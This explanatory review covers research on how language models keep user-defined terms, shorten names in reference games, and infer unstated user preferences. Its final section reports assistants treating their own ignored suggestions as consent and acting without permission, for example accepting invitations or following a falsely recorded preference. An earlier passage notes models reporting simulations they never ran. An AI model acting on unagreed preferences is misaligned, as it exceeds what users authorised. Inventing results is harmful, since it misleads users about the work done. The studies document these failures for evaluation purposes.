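A user is unlikely to contradict a definition outright, but the other two mistakes are easy to make. Someone who has renamed a thing will often call it by its old name out of habit, and in this experiment a single sentence that did so undid the definition. Using the redefined word in its ordinary sense weakened the definition less.

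Goworek and Dubossarsky also tried other wordings on 56 of the pairs, including one that began "For the rest of this conversation". With that wording, a compatible sentence no longer weakened the definition on average, but a competing sentence still lowered the probability of the defined word by nearly 30 percentage points. Stating how long a definition applies may therefore protect it from compatible sentences but not from competing ones.

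The reversals might occur because language models tend to favour words that have appeared recently, and the inserted sentence contains "mouse" in both cases. Goworek and Dubossarsky can't rule this out, but it is probably not the whole explanation, since the inserted sentences had little effect when there was no definition before them. The test also measured which word the model would write, whereas the instruction was about how to read a word, so a model that has gone back to writing "mouse" might still understand "letter" correctly.

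### Firm, tentative and unwanted definitions

Translation shows more directly how a model interprets a word. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models new meanings for 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and asked for English translations of sentences containing those nouns. For example, the word for "programmer" was supposed to mean "apple". The models used the new meaning in 75% of their translations. The figure was 86% when the sentence suited the new meaning, for example by mentioning ripeness, and 64% when it suited the old one.

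The models often used the new meaning even when instructed not to. One version of the prompt included an instruction to "ignore any newly created lexical rule", followed by the definition. The supplied meaning still appeared in 60% of translations, and seven of the nine models used it more often than not. People rarely give a definition immediately after asking the reader to ignore it, but the result suggests that a user who abandons a term may have trouble getting a model to stop using it.

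GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, was better at ignoring a supplied definition when told to. It still used the supplied meaning in 29% of cases, but in none once Wu and colleagues switched on its reasoning mode. When the prompt didn't tell it to ignore the definition, it continued to use the supplied meaning more than 99% of the time. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which then used the supplied meaning almost every time, whether or not they were told to ignore it.

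Replacing "means" with "may mean" in a definition cut use of the supplied meaning from 75% to 57%. Most of the drop came from sentences that suited the old meaning, where use fell from 64% to 39%. This is a sensible way to treat "may mean", but if a user writes "wave one could be the March survey" just to be polite, the model may treat the definition as optional.

Repeating the definition several times in a row did not help. With five copies between the task and the sentence to be translated, the models used the definition in 72% of cases. They used it in 87% of cases when one copy came before the task and another came after the sentence.

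Larger models used the supplied meaning more than smaller ones in all four families where Wu and colleagues compared sizes. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Inverse Scaling contest. The larger models aren't necessarily better at handling definitions, though, because they also used the meanings they were told to ignore.

### Invented words

A user can avoid the old meaning by making up a new term. In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), GPT-4o received definitions of ten invented phrases, including "to wink at Pringles". It correctly interpreted new uses of all ten, even when the wording changed, as in "I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles". In WinoDict, an older test mentioned by Wu and colleagues, Google's PaLM-540B did worse with new meanings for familiar words than with made-up words.

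Models can also learn something about a made-up word from the way people use it, without a definition. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced real words with a nonsense word such as "dax", so "Susie learned to ski last winter" became "Susie learned to dax last winter". Llama-3 8B saw four example sentences for each of four replaced words, then had to pick which of the four belonged in a new sentence. It was right 71% of the time with sentences spoken to children and 78% with a more varied collection, compared with 25% for guessing. Extra training on thousands of such puzzles made it better at telling new words apart and defining them.

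However, a quarter of the answers were wrong, even on an easy test with only four choices. A user who starts saying "the dax figures" without explanation can't be sure the model has understood exactly which figures they mean.

### A definition given fifty turns ago

None of these experiments shows whether a definition still works fifty turns later. They put the definition and the test in the same short prompt, often only a sentence or two apart. In a real conversation, thousands of words may separate them, many of them written by the model. Its correct uses of the term could strengthen the definition, while a wrong use might act like the contradicting sentence about the mouse in the envelope. Goworek and Dubossarsky also tested only a single slip, but a user may switch between the old name and the new one dozens of times.

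The closest test over many turns is *Hy-MultiTurn*, a set of 209 Chinese conversations between 12 and 76 turns long. Some of its tasks need memory similar to what a redefined word would require, though it does not test redefined words themselves. In one task, the user sets out how to handle support tickets about refund evidence. Later, after a different kind of ticket has come up, the user asks, "Does it still go that way?" The model has to connect "it" with the refund tickets, which the user introduced more than 20 turns earlier. Other tasks require the latest price after the user has revised it several times.

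*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on these conversations. The best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because models found them difficult, and a single mistake counts as failure even though some tasks have more than a hundred requirements, so the result doesn't show that models lose track of most long conversations. But it does give reason to doubt that a model will keep applying a definition just because it is still in the context window.

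A more direct test does not seem to exist yet, but it would not be difficult to build. Researchers could define a term in the first turn and check how the model uses it at turns 5, 20 and 50. They could compare conversations in which the user keeps using the term, stops using it, or repeatedly returns to the old name.

### How safe is "wave one"?

"Wave one" should be easier than most of the examples above, because its new meaning is close to the usual one. The March survey did come before the June survey. If the user had called June "wave one" because the report discusses it first, the definition would have gone against the normal order, and the finding about the days of the week suggests that this order could be hard to override.

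The definition of "wave one" mainly narrows the phrase to one particular survey. A contract in Wu and Xiao's study similarly defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. A later clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether that clause covers a similar name that is not on the list, and it answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. If the definition of "wave one" disappeared from the thread, the model could make the same kind of mistake with somebody else's survey, and it would probably sound just as confident.

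While the definition is still in the model's context, the user can sometimes write "the March survey" instead of "wave one" without much risk. This competing use may lead the model to write "the March survey" too, but both names refer to the same figures. A remark about another organization's "wave one" is more likely to cause confusion, because it brings back the general meaning and adds a second survey that the term could refer to.

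If that happens at turn 40, the user's best option is probably to restate the definition in the same message as the next request: "In our report, 'wave one' means only the March survey." Calling the survey "the March wave" from the beginning is even simpler, and that name still makes sense if the model loses the definition.

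## Do people and models develop a shared shorthand?

Shorthand develops through use, whereas a user can define a term like "wave one" in a single message. For example, "the chart of response rates by region" becomes "the regional chart" and then "regions". People easily shorten names this way with each other. Models can often follow a shortened name, but they tend to keep writing the long version unless a prompt or extra training makes them stop. Even then, a person and a model can misunderstand each other more often than two people do.

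### How people shorten a name

Most of the evidence comes from the repeated reference game, in which two people have to talk about the same hard-to-name objects several times. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students with a screen between them and gave each the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a figure made from simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and described them so that the other, the matcher, could arrange their own cards to match.

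Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that the two people produce each description together. The director proposes one, and the matcher either accepts it, often just by moving on, or asks for a clearer one. Both try to keep their combined effort low. In an everyday example from the paper, one speaker mentions staying until Monday, and the other checks that this means a week from tomorrow before they continue.

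That effort falls quickly with practice. One pair in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (1992) used 54 words to agree on which figure they meant the first time, 11 the third time and 4 the sixth.

In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) tracked which words disappeared from the typed conversations of 83 pairs who each went through 12 tangrams six times. Directors tended to drop whole phrases at once. By the last round they used 94% fewer pronouns but only 59% fewer nouns, which left short labels built around a noun. In an older example that the paper cites, "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini". Words that a director had first used for only one figure were more likely to survive than words used for several. Different pairs settled on different labels for the same figure.

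Directors also responded to evidence that the matcher had understood, shortening a description more after the matcher had picked the right figure than after a mistake. The effect was specific to the figure, since a mistake on one tangram did not make the description of the next one longer. Matchers had less to ask as the game went on, and the share who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

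Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact, a temporary understanding between two people about how to see an object. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes their 1996 experiment, in which people first called an object "the shoe". When other shoes appeared beside it, they switched to "the pennyloafer". Many kept that name after the other shoes had gone, although "the shoe" would again have been enough to identify it.

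A pact applies only between the people who made it. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the matcher after six rounds, directors went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. A user who writes "regions" in a new chat is in much the same position as a director who says "martini" to a new matcher.

### Learning what words mean to one partner

Hawkins and colleagues explain these patterns with a Bayesian theory in which people infer what words mean to their current partner. The prior is what the words mean in the wider community, and the conversation supplies the evidence:

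P(φ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ)

Here φ (phi) is one possible set of meanings the partner might be using, D is the conversation so far, and Θ (theta) is the community's usual meanings. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A set of meanings starts out more probable if many people share it, and becomes more probable if it fits the partner's responses. With a new partner, D is empty, so the speaker relies only on the community's meanings. If several partners use a word the same way, the speaker also revises their idea of the community's meanings, so a private label can spread.

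The theory also needs a reason for speakers to use fewer words. It assigns each possible description a score, which in simplified form is:

score = (1 − w) × log p − w × number of words

In this formula, p is the chance that the partner will understand the description, and w is the weight the speaker gives to brevity. Speakers usually choose the description with the higher score.

Suppose w is 0.1 and the user is 98% sure that the model will understand "the chart of response rates by region". That seven-word name scores about −0.72. If "regions" has only a 30% chance of being understood, it scores −1.18 and the user keeps the long name. Once the model has handled "the regional chart" correctly a few times, the chance might rise to 80%. "Regions" then scores −0.30, so the user switches to it. With these invented numbers, the two names score about the same when "regions" has a 50% chance.

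If w were 0, the user would have no reason to save words. They would use the long name until "regions" was just as certain to be understood, and then would have no preference between the two. The theory therefore predicts that a speaker who doesn't mind using extra words may learn exactly what the partner understands and still not shorten anything.

### Models as listeners and speakers

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, on six rounds of the game with four similar photographs. As matchers, the models received messages from recorded games between people, so the descriptions got shorter over the rounds, as they normally do between people. GPT-4 became more accurate over the rounds, much as people did. The other models improved less, or only in simplified versions of the game.

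None of the five models spontaneously shortened its descriptions when it was the director. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while the two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves.

Hua and Artzi then gave the directors increasingly direct instructions. GPT-4 and Claude wrote less when advised to provide no more information than necessary. Gemini also wrote less when explicitly told to shorten its messages, but all three models kept introducing new words, so the matcher had to interpret a new description each time. The messages became short and stable only when the prompt also told the models to reuse their earlier words and then keep the resulting wording. IDEFICS and LLaVA did not shorten their messages when told to.

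### People with people, models with models

Two years later, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues compared three kinds of pair in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026): two people, two copies of GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, with each of ten tangrams coming up once per block. After each round, both partners learned whether the matcher had chosen correctly, and they swapped roles. Nobody told the human players whether their partner was a person or a model, but 83% of those paired with GPT-5 guessed it was an AI.

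Besides accuracy and length, Jones and colleagues measured how much wording each description shared with the previous description of the same figure. They divided the number of words the two had in common by the number of distinct words across both, so a score of 1 would mean identical vocabulary.

| Pair | Accuracy, start to end | Words per description | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
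| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout; about twice the human score by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 formed conventions. Their accuracy in the first block was poor, so they could not have relied only on one copy understanding whatever the other wrote. They learned from the game, reached 86% accuracy by the second block, and kept descriptions that worked. But those descriptions stayed almost as long as at the start.

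The mixed pairs also improved, but ended far behind both other types of pair. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. They also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to another person, which may have slowed the shortening further.

People described the figures with analogies, such as "the ice skater", far more often than GPT-5 did. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions into analogies, geometric accounts of the shapes, and mixtures of the two. Analogies made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs but 5% in pairs of models. A person who thinks of a figure as an ice skater has to work out that a list of triangles and angles describes the same figure.

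In a second experiment, the researchers changed the prompt so that GPT-5 would use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. For example, a description might shrink from "leaping dancer" plus a list of body parts to "leaping dancer" alone. They chose the wording by testing prompts on pairs of models until the descriptions resembled human ones. They then compared 39 mixed pairs using the new prompt with 39 mixed pairs using the original prompt and with 32 human pairs.

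With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were as short as those between people. Their mix of analogies and geometry also looked much more human, and 59% of players took GPT-5 for a person. Accuracy rose slightly, but both accuracy and the amount of shared wording remained well below those of human pairs. When two copies of GPT-5 were paired using the new prompt, they were accurate, consistent and brief.

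### A conflicting result

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of large vision-language models (LVLMs), which process both images and text, got worse with practice. The study used photographs of baskets instead of tangrams. The same director described 12 baskets over four rounds, and the partners could chat freely about each one. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off.

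The 32 human pairs improved from 80% to over 90%, while the 18 model pairs fell from 92% to 77%. The models started out using about three times as many words as people and did not shorten their messages. Human matchers usually replied with something like "got it", while GPT-5.2 often repeated the director's whole description before placing the basket.

Mixed pairs did badly whether the model or the person directed. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by an average of about 15 percentage points per round, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. When the person directed, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve. Giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning, or pairing it with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, did not produce steady improvement matching that of the human pairs, but the researchers ran each variation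 at most twice.

Members of both teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 play five rounds of the basket game. In their prompts, some pairs were asked to be concise but informative, while others were required to use descriptions of one or two words in later rounds.

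With the general advice, GPT-5.2 used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 used 710, and neither became much briefer over the game. The explicit prompt reduced these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5 cut its descriptions from about five words per basket in the first round to under three in the last, with labels such as "tall cylinder" and "rect picnic". By the last round, it was reusing all of its wording and was still right 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.2. In the few less accurate games with the explicit prompt, the pairs settled on labels such as "dark round basket" that could fit more than one basket.

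The follow-up concludes that the prompts explain the conflict, but this seems only partly true. Both original studies had already found that models do not shorten much by default. They disagreed mainly about accuracy, which was high with both prompts in the follow-up.

The difference in accuracy is more likely due to the images from earlier rounds, which were missing from the models' context in the first basket study. Jones and colleagues kept past images in the context, and so did the follow-up. Without them, a model can read that the last round's basket was a "tall cylinder" but has no picture to connect with the phrase. The follow-up did not isolate the effect of the images, and it also changed how the matcher received information about the current round.

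### Training on success and brevity

Prompts like these are written for one game. Two groups of researchers have instead trained models to shorten their language without being told to. Both methods change the model's weights before the conversation starts, and it then forms each new convention from its context.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, on games between a speaker model and a listener model.

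1. Both models receive the same four images. The speaker writes four alternative descriptions of the target image.
2. The listener guesses an image from each description.
3. A program picks the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It pairs this one with every alternative that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. The program adds one of the four attempts to the history and moves on to the next target. A game has 20 targets, so each image comes up five times.
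5. Training then adjusts the speaker's weights to make the preferred description in each pair more likely than the other.

The program never compares a description with the one from the previous round, so the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for getting shorter over time. They probably get shorter because a brief description is more likely to succeed once the listener has seen a longer one. The shortest successful description may need several details early in a game but only a word or two later.

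The trained models then played with human listeners. With photographs, messages became 41% shorter over the game and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end, people also responded faster to these models than to models without this training.

Rewarding only success or only brevity did not work. A model trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages became 7% longer over the game. In tests with a GPT-5-mini listener, training only for brevity reduced accuracy on photographs almost to chance.

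### Training on human conversation

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took their examples from 2,000 television scripts. They used a program to find places where characters mentioned something and later called it by a shorter name. For each later mention, they paired a preferred line, which used the short name from the script, with a rejected line, which repeated the long name from the first mention.

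Training only on these pairs could have taught the model to use short names before anybody knew what they meant. The researchers therefore added about 10,000 pairs in which the full name was right for a first mention. They also taught the model to write a special marker before naming something that had already come up, which made it decide whether a mention was new before choosing the words. The model first learned to place the marker, while a penalty kept the rest of its behaviour close to the original. In a second stage, it learned from the pairs which names to prefer.

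Hua and colleagues tested the result on a game unlike the scripts, in which the speaker had to describe everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them. Without the extra training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B all failed to form conventions and often wrote more as the game went on, so trouble with images is unlikely to explain the earlier failures. After training, Gemma shortened its messages by 26% over six rounds and Llama by 14%. Their accuracy improved during the game and ended close to that of the original models. The training hardly changed their scores on a test of general ability.

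People still did better, averaging 17 characters per message by the end, compared with 31 for Gemma. But the human average excludes the 35.5% of human players who kept changing their wording, some of whom apparently thought the rules required it. Vaduguru and colleagues also found that some human speakers stayed wordy and inconsistent, so the neat shortening reported in many studies does not describe everyone.

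Training on television scripts carried over to a new kind of task, but the listener in that test was GPT-4o-mini, not a person. The model trained on simulated games worked with real people, but they played the same type of game as in its training.

### Why do mixed pairs struggle?

The simplest explanation for long messages is that writing them takes a model no effort. People have to type every word while their partner waits. A model has no such reason to be brief, and Vaduguru and colleagues note that training on human ratings tends to make replies longer. The evidence for this explanation is good. GPT-5 learned to communicate almost perfectly with a copy of itself, but its messages stayed the same length, as the scoring formula predicts when w is 0. Penalizing longer messages in training made them shorter.

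Mixed pairs still made many mistakes after GPT-5's messages had become as short as a person's, so the effort of producing messages cannot explain those mistakes. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models interpret the figures differently. Two copies of GPT-5 start with the same tendencies, so a label that suits one is likely to suit the other, but a person may see something else in the same figure. Prompting the model to use analogies doesn't remove this difference, because a label like "leaping dancer" helps only if the partner can also see a dancer in the figure.

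The success of the tangram model from Vaduguru and colleagues fits this explanation. Before the simulated games, they adjusted the model's image-processing component using people's descriptions of tangrams. The model may therefore have interpreted the figures more like its human listeners from the start. It also had an easier task, with four figures to tell apart instead of ten, so its success only suggests that the explanation is right.

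Another possible cause is that the model adjusts too little to whether its last description worked. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people directing either other people or GPT-5 reused more of a description's wording if it had succeeded, as did models directing other models. GPT-5 showed no clear sign of this when directing a person. The humanlike prompt restored the pattern, but accuracy still lagged, so its absence can't be the main cause of the remaining gap. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

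Of the three explanations, the idea that people and models see the figures differently best accounts for the errors that remain when messages are short. No experiment has tested this directly. Researchers could test it by pairing people with models that learned from human descriptions of the figures and with otherwise identical models that did not.

### Shorthand in ordinary chat

The chart in the editing session is much easier to name than a tangram because the user and the model can both read its title, which is where "regions" comes from. Disagreements about what a shape looks like should matter less here, so the main problem is probably that the model keeps writing the full title instead of "regions".

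Hua and colleagues found signs of this in more ordinary conversations. They took 481 places where a human agent, answering questions about public services such as social security, had shortened a name used earlier. A model then wrote the same part of the reply, and GPT-4o judged which version used the more concise name. The human version won 168 times to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 76, and 192 times to GPT-4o's 73, with most of the rest tied. The sample favours the human agents because it includes only places where they had cut at least two words. The trained Gemma model still won slightly more often than the humans, 109 times to 97.

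Ordinary chat also provides less feedback than a reference game, where both players find out after every round whether the matcher was right. A user who asks for a new caption on "regions" will notice if the model edits the wrong chart, but is unlikely to confirm each time that it edited the right one. If the model writes out the chart's full title, the user will understand it and probably say nothing, so the model gets no evidence that a shorter name would have been welcome.

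The newest model in any of these experiments was GPT-5.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 may shorten names more readily. If a model doesn't, the results for explicit prompts suggest that the user can help by writing, "Let's both call this chart 'regions' from now on", which makes the shorthand both a definition and a standing instruction. If the report later gains a second chart with regional figures, the name will need to be longer again, just as "the shoe" became "the pennyloafer".

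## Can a model infer preferences that the user never states?

The user with the report has never mentioned opening sentences, so the model has to infer the preference from what the user deletes. Models can do this fairly well when the possible preferences are few and clearly laid out, and training can make them much better at it. They have more trouble when they must decide for themselves what the user might want or where a preference applies. They also sometimes act on preferences the user never expressed, including ideas they suggested themselves.

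### What a choice reveals

In an invented example, an assistant is trying to infer whether a user booking flights mainly wants a low price or mainly wants to fly direct. It starts with even odds. The user then picks a direct flight that costs more than a flight with a stop. A user who mainly wants a low price would make that choice with probability 0.2, and a user who mainly wants to fly direct would make it with probability 0.8. The choice is four times as likely if the user wants direct flights, so the odds become 4 to 1 (80%) in favor of direct flights. A second choice of the same kind multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1 (94%), and a third takes them to 64 to 1 (98%).

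A choice would reveal little if the direct flight were also the cheapest, because both kinds of user would probably pick it. The assistant may also have left out the right hypothesis. Direct flights are usually shorter, so somebody who hates long journeys could easily make the same three choices, and the assistant would be 98% sure of the wrong explanation.

### Five rounds of flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one to a simulated user, who then revealed which flight they preferred. After each round, the researchers checked how often the model picked the user's favourite flight in 100 new sets of three.

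Each simulated user gave each of four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price meant a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 meant that price didn't matter. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. The user scored each flight by multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding the results, and always chose the flight with the highest score.

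Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, as a standard for comparison. It begins by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, averages the weights of those who remain, and recommends the flight that scores highest on the averages. Many users are still possible after a single choice, so even this ideal learner was right only 58% of the time after the first round and 81% after the fifth.

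The language models did much worse than the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models, rose from 45% to 58%, which only matched the Bayesian Assistant's score after one round. People who took the assistant's role, with a smaller set of simulated users, improved from 39% to 47%.

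More evidence did not help Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy was still 37% after 30 rounds. But the model had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed. When the researchers asked it to rate the user's preference for each feature and had a program choose flights from those ratings, accuracy was 48%. When they also gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in words, the program's accuracy rose to 62%, but Gemma's own recommendations reached only 38%. This small model therefore had trouble both inferring preferences and applying them, much as other models can restate an instruction without following it.

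*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw a person's film ratings one turn at a time, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted how that person would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

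Qiu and colleagues also collected flight choices from 500 real people. On these choices, the untrained models did well after one round but did not improve with more. The researchers attribute this to most people having predictable tastes, such as liking cheaper flights, so a model can do well without learning anything about the individual. A user with ordinary preferences might therefore think the model has adapted to them when it has only made a good general guess. Users with unusual tastes most need the model to adapt, but in tests with simulated users, Gemma did worse the further a user's preferences were from its starting assumptions.

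### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations about flights. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations and was often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in the final round.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
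|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same order in all three tasks. None of these models had trained on hotels or shopping. The hotel task, whose four features are distance, price, rating and amenities, closely resembles the flight task. Shopping is harder because the model had to read descriptions of real products and work out that a user wanted, for example, a machine-washable shirt. Training directly on shopping conversations still worked better, and took Gemma to 84%.

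A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from correct answers. This is probably because the guesses depend only on the user's earlier choices, so a model can learn how to get from those choices to a recommendation. Before the user's first choice, nothing in the conversation explains why one flight is correct, so a model trained on correct answers has to imitate knowledge it couldn't have. Qiu and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the advantage and rejected both.

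The trained models also improved from round to round with real people. Both they and the Bayesian Assistant were less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match the preferences they had stated beforehand. Somebody may say they care most about price and then pay more for a later departure. The models trained on guesses handled such inconsistencies better than the Bayesian Assistant, which rules out users on the assumption that people always choose consistently.

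### What the training changes inside the model

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming a similar view of the user. In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained on guesses recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers.

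The researchers used simple decoders to estimate, from each model's internal vectors, the probability it assigned to each possible weight for price, duration and so on. They call these estimates the model's beliefs. Both trained versions' beliefs resembled the Bayesian Assistant's, but the guess-trained version's were closer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models used these beliefs by changing them. They averaged the internal vectors from conversations with, for example, users who strongly preferred cheap flights, and blended the result into the model during a different conversation. A model that relies on its beliefs should then change its recommendation only when the new belief favors a different flight. The guess-trained version responded correctly 77% of the time, and the answer-trained version 52%, which is close to chance. Giving the answer-trained version the guess-trained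 version's beliefs raised its score only to 61%, so inaccurate beliefs were not its only problem.

The researchers also fed each version's decoded beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the guess-trained version, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs nearly as well as it could. For the answer-trained version, agreement rose by 9 points, to 78%, so that model had information about the user that it did not fully use.

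### Do newer models still have this problem?

The untrained models in the flight study are old and lack the built-in reasoning of current models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models with such reasoning can mostly do the arithmetic. They invented classes of proteins, told the models how likely each measurement was for each class, and asked for updated probabilities as results came in. Without reasoning, the models' answers were far from the exact probabilities after a few measurements, but three open models from 2026 came close when they used reasoning. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when it could run code. Without that tool, models sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run.

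*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 54 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, could infer people's preferences from records of their daily lives. For 28 to 44 days, 42 people kept logs of their meals, work, shopping and other activities. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the models had to predict the answers from the logs. The best model got 55.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. When the models also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, the best score was 73.2%.

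These scores depend on the logs as well as the model's reasoning. About half of the logged events were synthetic, added to fill gaps in the real records, and a log may contain little evidence about some of the questions. A diary of meals and purchases also differs from a conversation in which the user corrects the model's work. Still, the contrast with the protein task suggests that the hard part for strong models is now deciding which preferences could explain the evidence.

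### Preferences that apply only in some settings

A user may want opposite things in different settings. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who focuses on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, after earlier disagreements, and on computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. A model that learned a single rule from this researcher's feedback would favor the wrong methods for one of the two co-authors.

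*CUPID* contains 756 histories, each with eight conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. In each conversation, the user mentions the setting and then criticizes the assistant's replies until one is satisfactory, hinting at a preference without stating it. After the eight conversations, the user makes a new request in one of the earlier settings, and the model has to predict what the user will want. The eight conversations total about 8,200 tokens, which fit easily in the context window.

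The researchers had GPT-4o break each preference into separate requirements and compare the tested model's list with the true one. Precision is the share of the model's requirements that belong to the true preference, and recall is the share of the true requirements that the model found. None of the ten models tested, all from early 2025 or before, exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall, so about half of the requirements it inferred were not part of the true preference.

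Much of the difficulty was in choosing which conversations to learn from. When Kim and colleagues removed the conversations about other settings, Claude's precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. They also examined 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had taken the preference from the wrong setting in 86% of its 50, and Llama 3.1 405B had done so in 40%. In another 50%, Llama had relied on the request itself or on common sense instead of the user's feedback.

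Applying a preference was much easier here than in the flight test. When told the true preference, seven of the ten models wrote replies that GPT-4o scored above 9 out of 10. When they had to infer it from the conversations, the models' average scores ranged from 4.8 to 7.7. So for a writing task like the report, a model that infers the right rule can probably follow it at least once.

The models also did better when the relevant conversations came near the end of the history. As a result, if the user in the editing session spends ten turns cutting chart captions to a few words and then returns to the main text, the model may write paragraphs that are too terse.

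### Mistaking silence for consent

Suppose the model writes at the end of a reply that it will finish every section of the report with a one-line summary from now on. The user pastes in the next section without mentioning the summaries. They may like the idea or may not have noticed it.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases with assistants that can send messages, make bookings and buy things. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user tells it to make that the default. In another, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept if the user agreed to the offer, and otherwise ask first.

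With the whole history in its context, DeepSeek-Flash acted without asking in 60% of cases where the user had explicitly accepted a proposal, 50% where the user had carried on with the immediate task without agreeing to anything lasting, and 47% where the user had ignored the proposal. The accepted and ignored groups had 40 cases each, so the gap between them is about five cases.

The main experiment tested four small, fast models: DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A model was correct only if it acted when the user had accepted a proposal and asked when the user had ignored the same one. With the full history, the four models were correct in only 3% to 14% of pairs. A model that always asks would score zero, so low scores alone don't prove that the models were acting without permission. But the models were treating their own suggestions as evidence of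 what the user wanted. An ignored proposal raised the rate at which they later carried out the action by 23 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with histories in which the assistant had never proposed it.

Memory software can make the mistake harder to notice. In another case, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport would expire. The memory program LangMem still recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". All four models later followed this supposed preference without checking.

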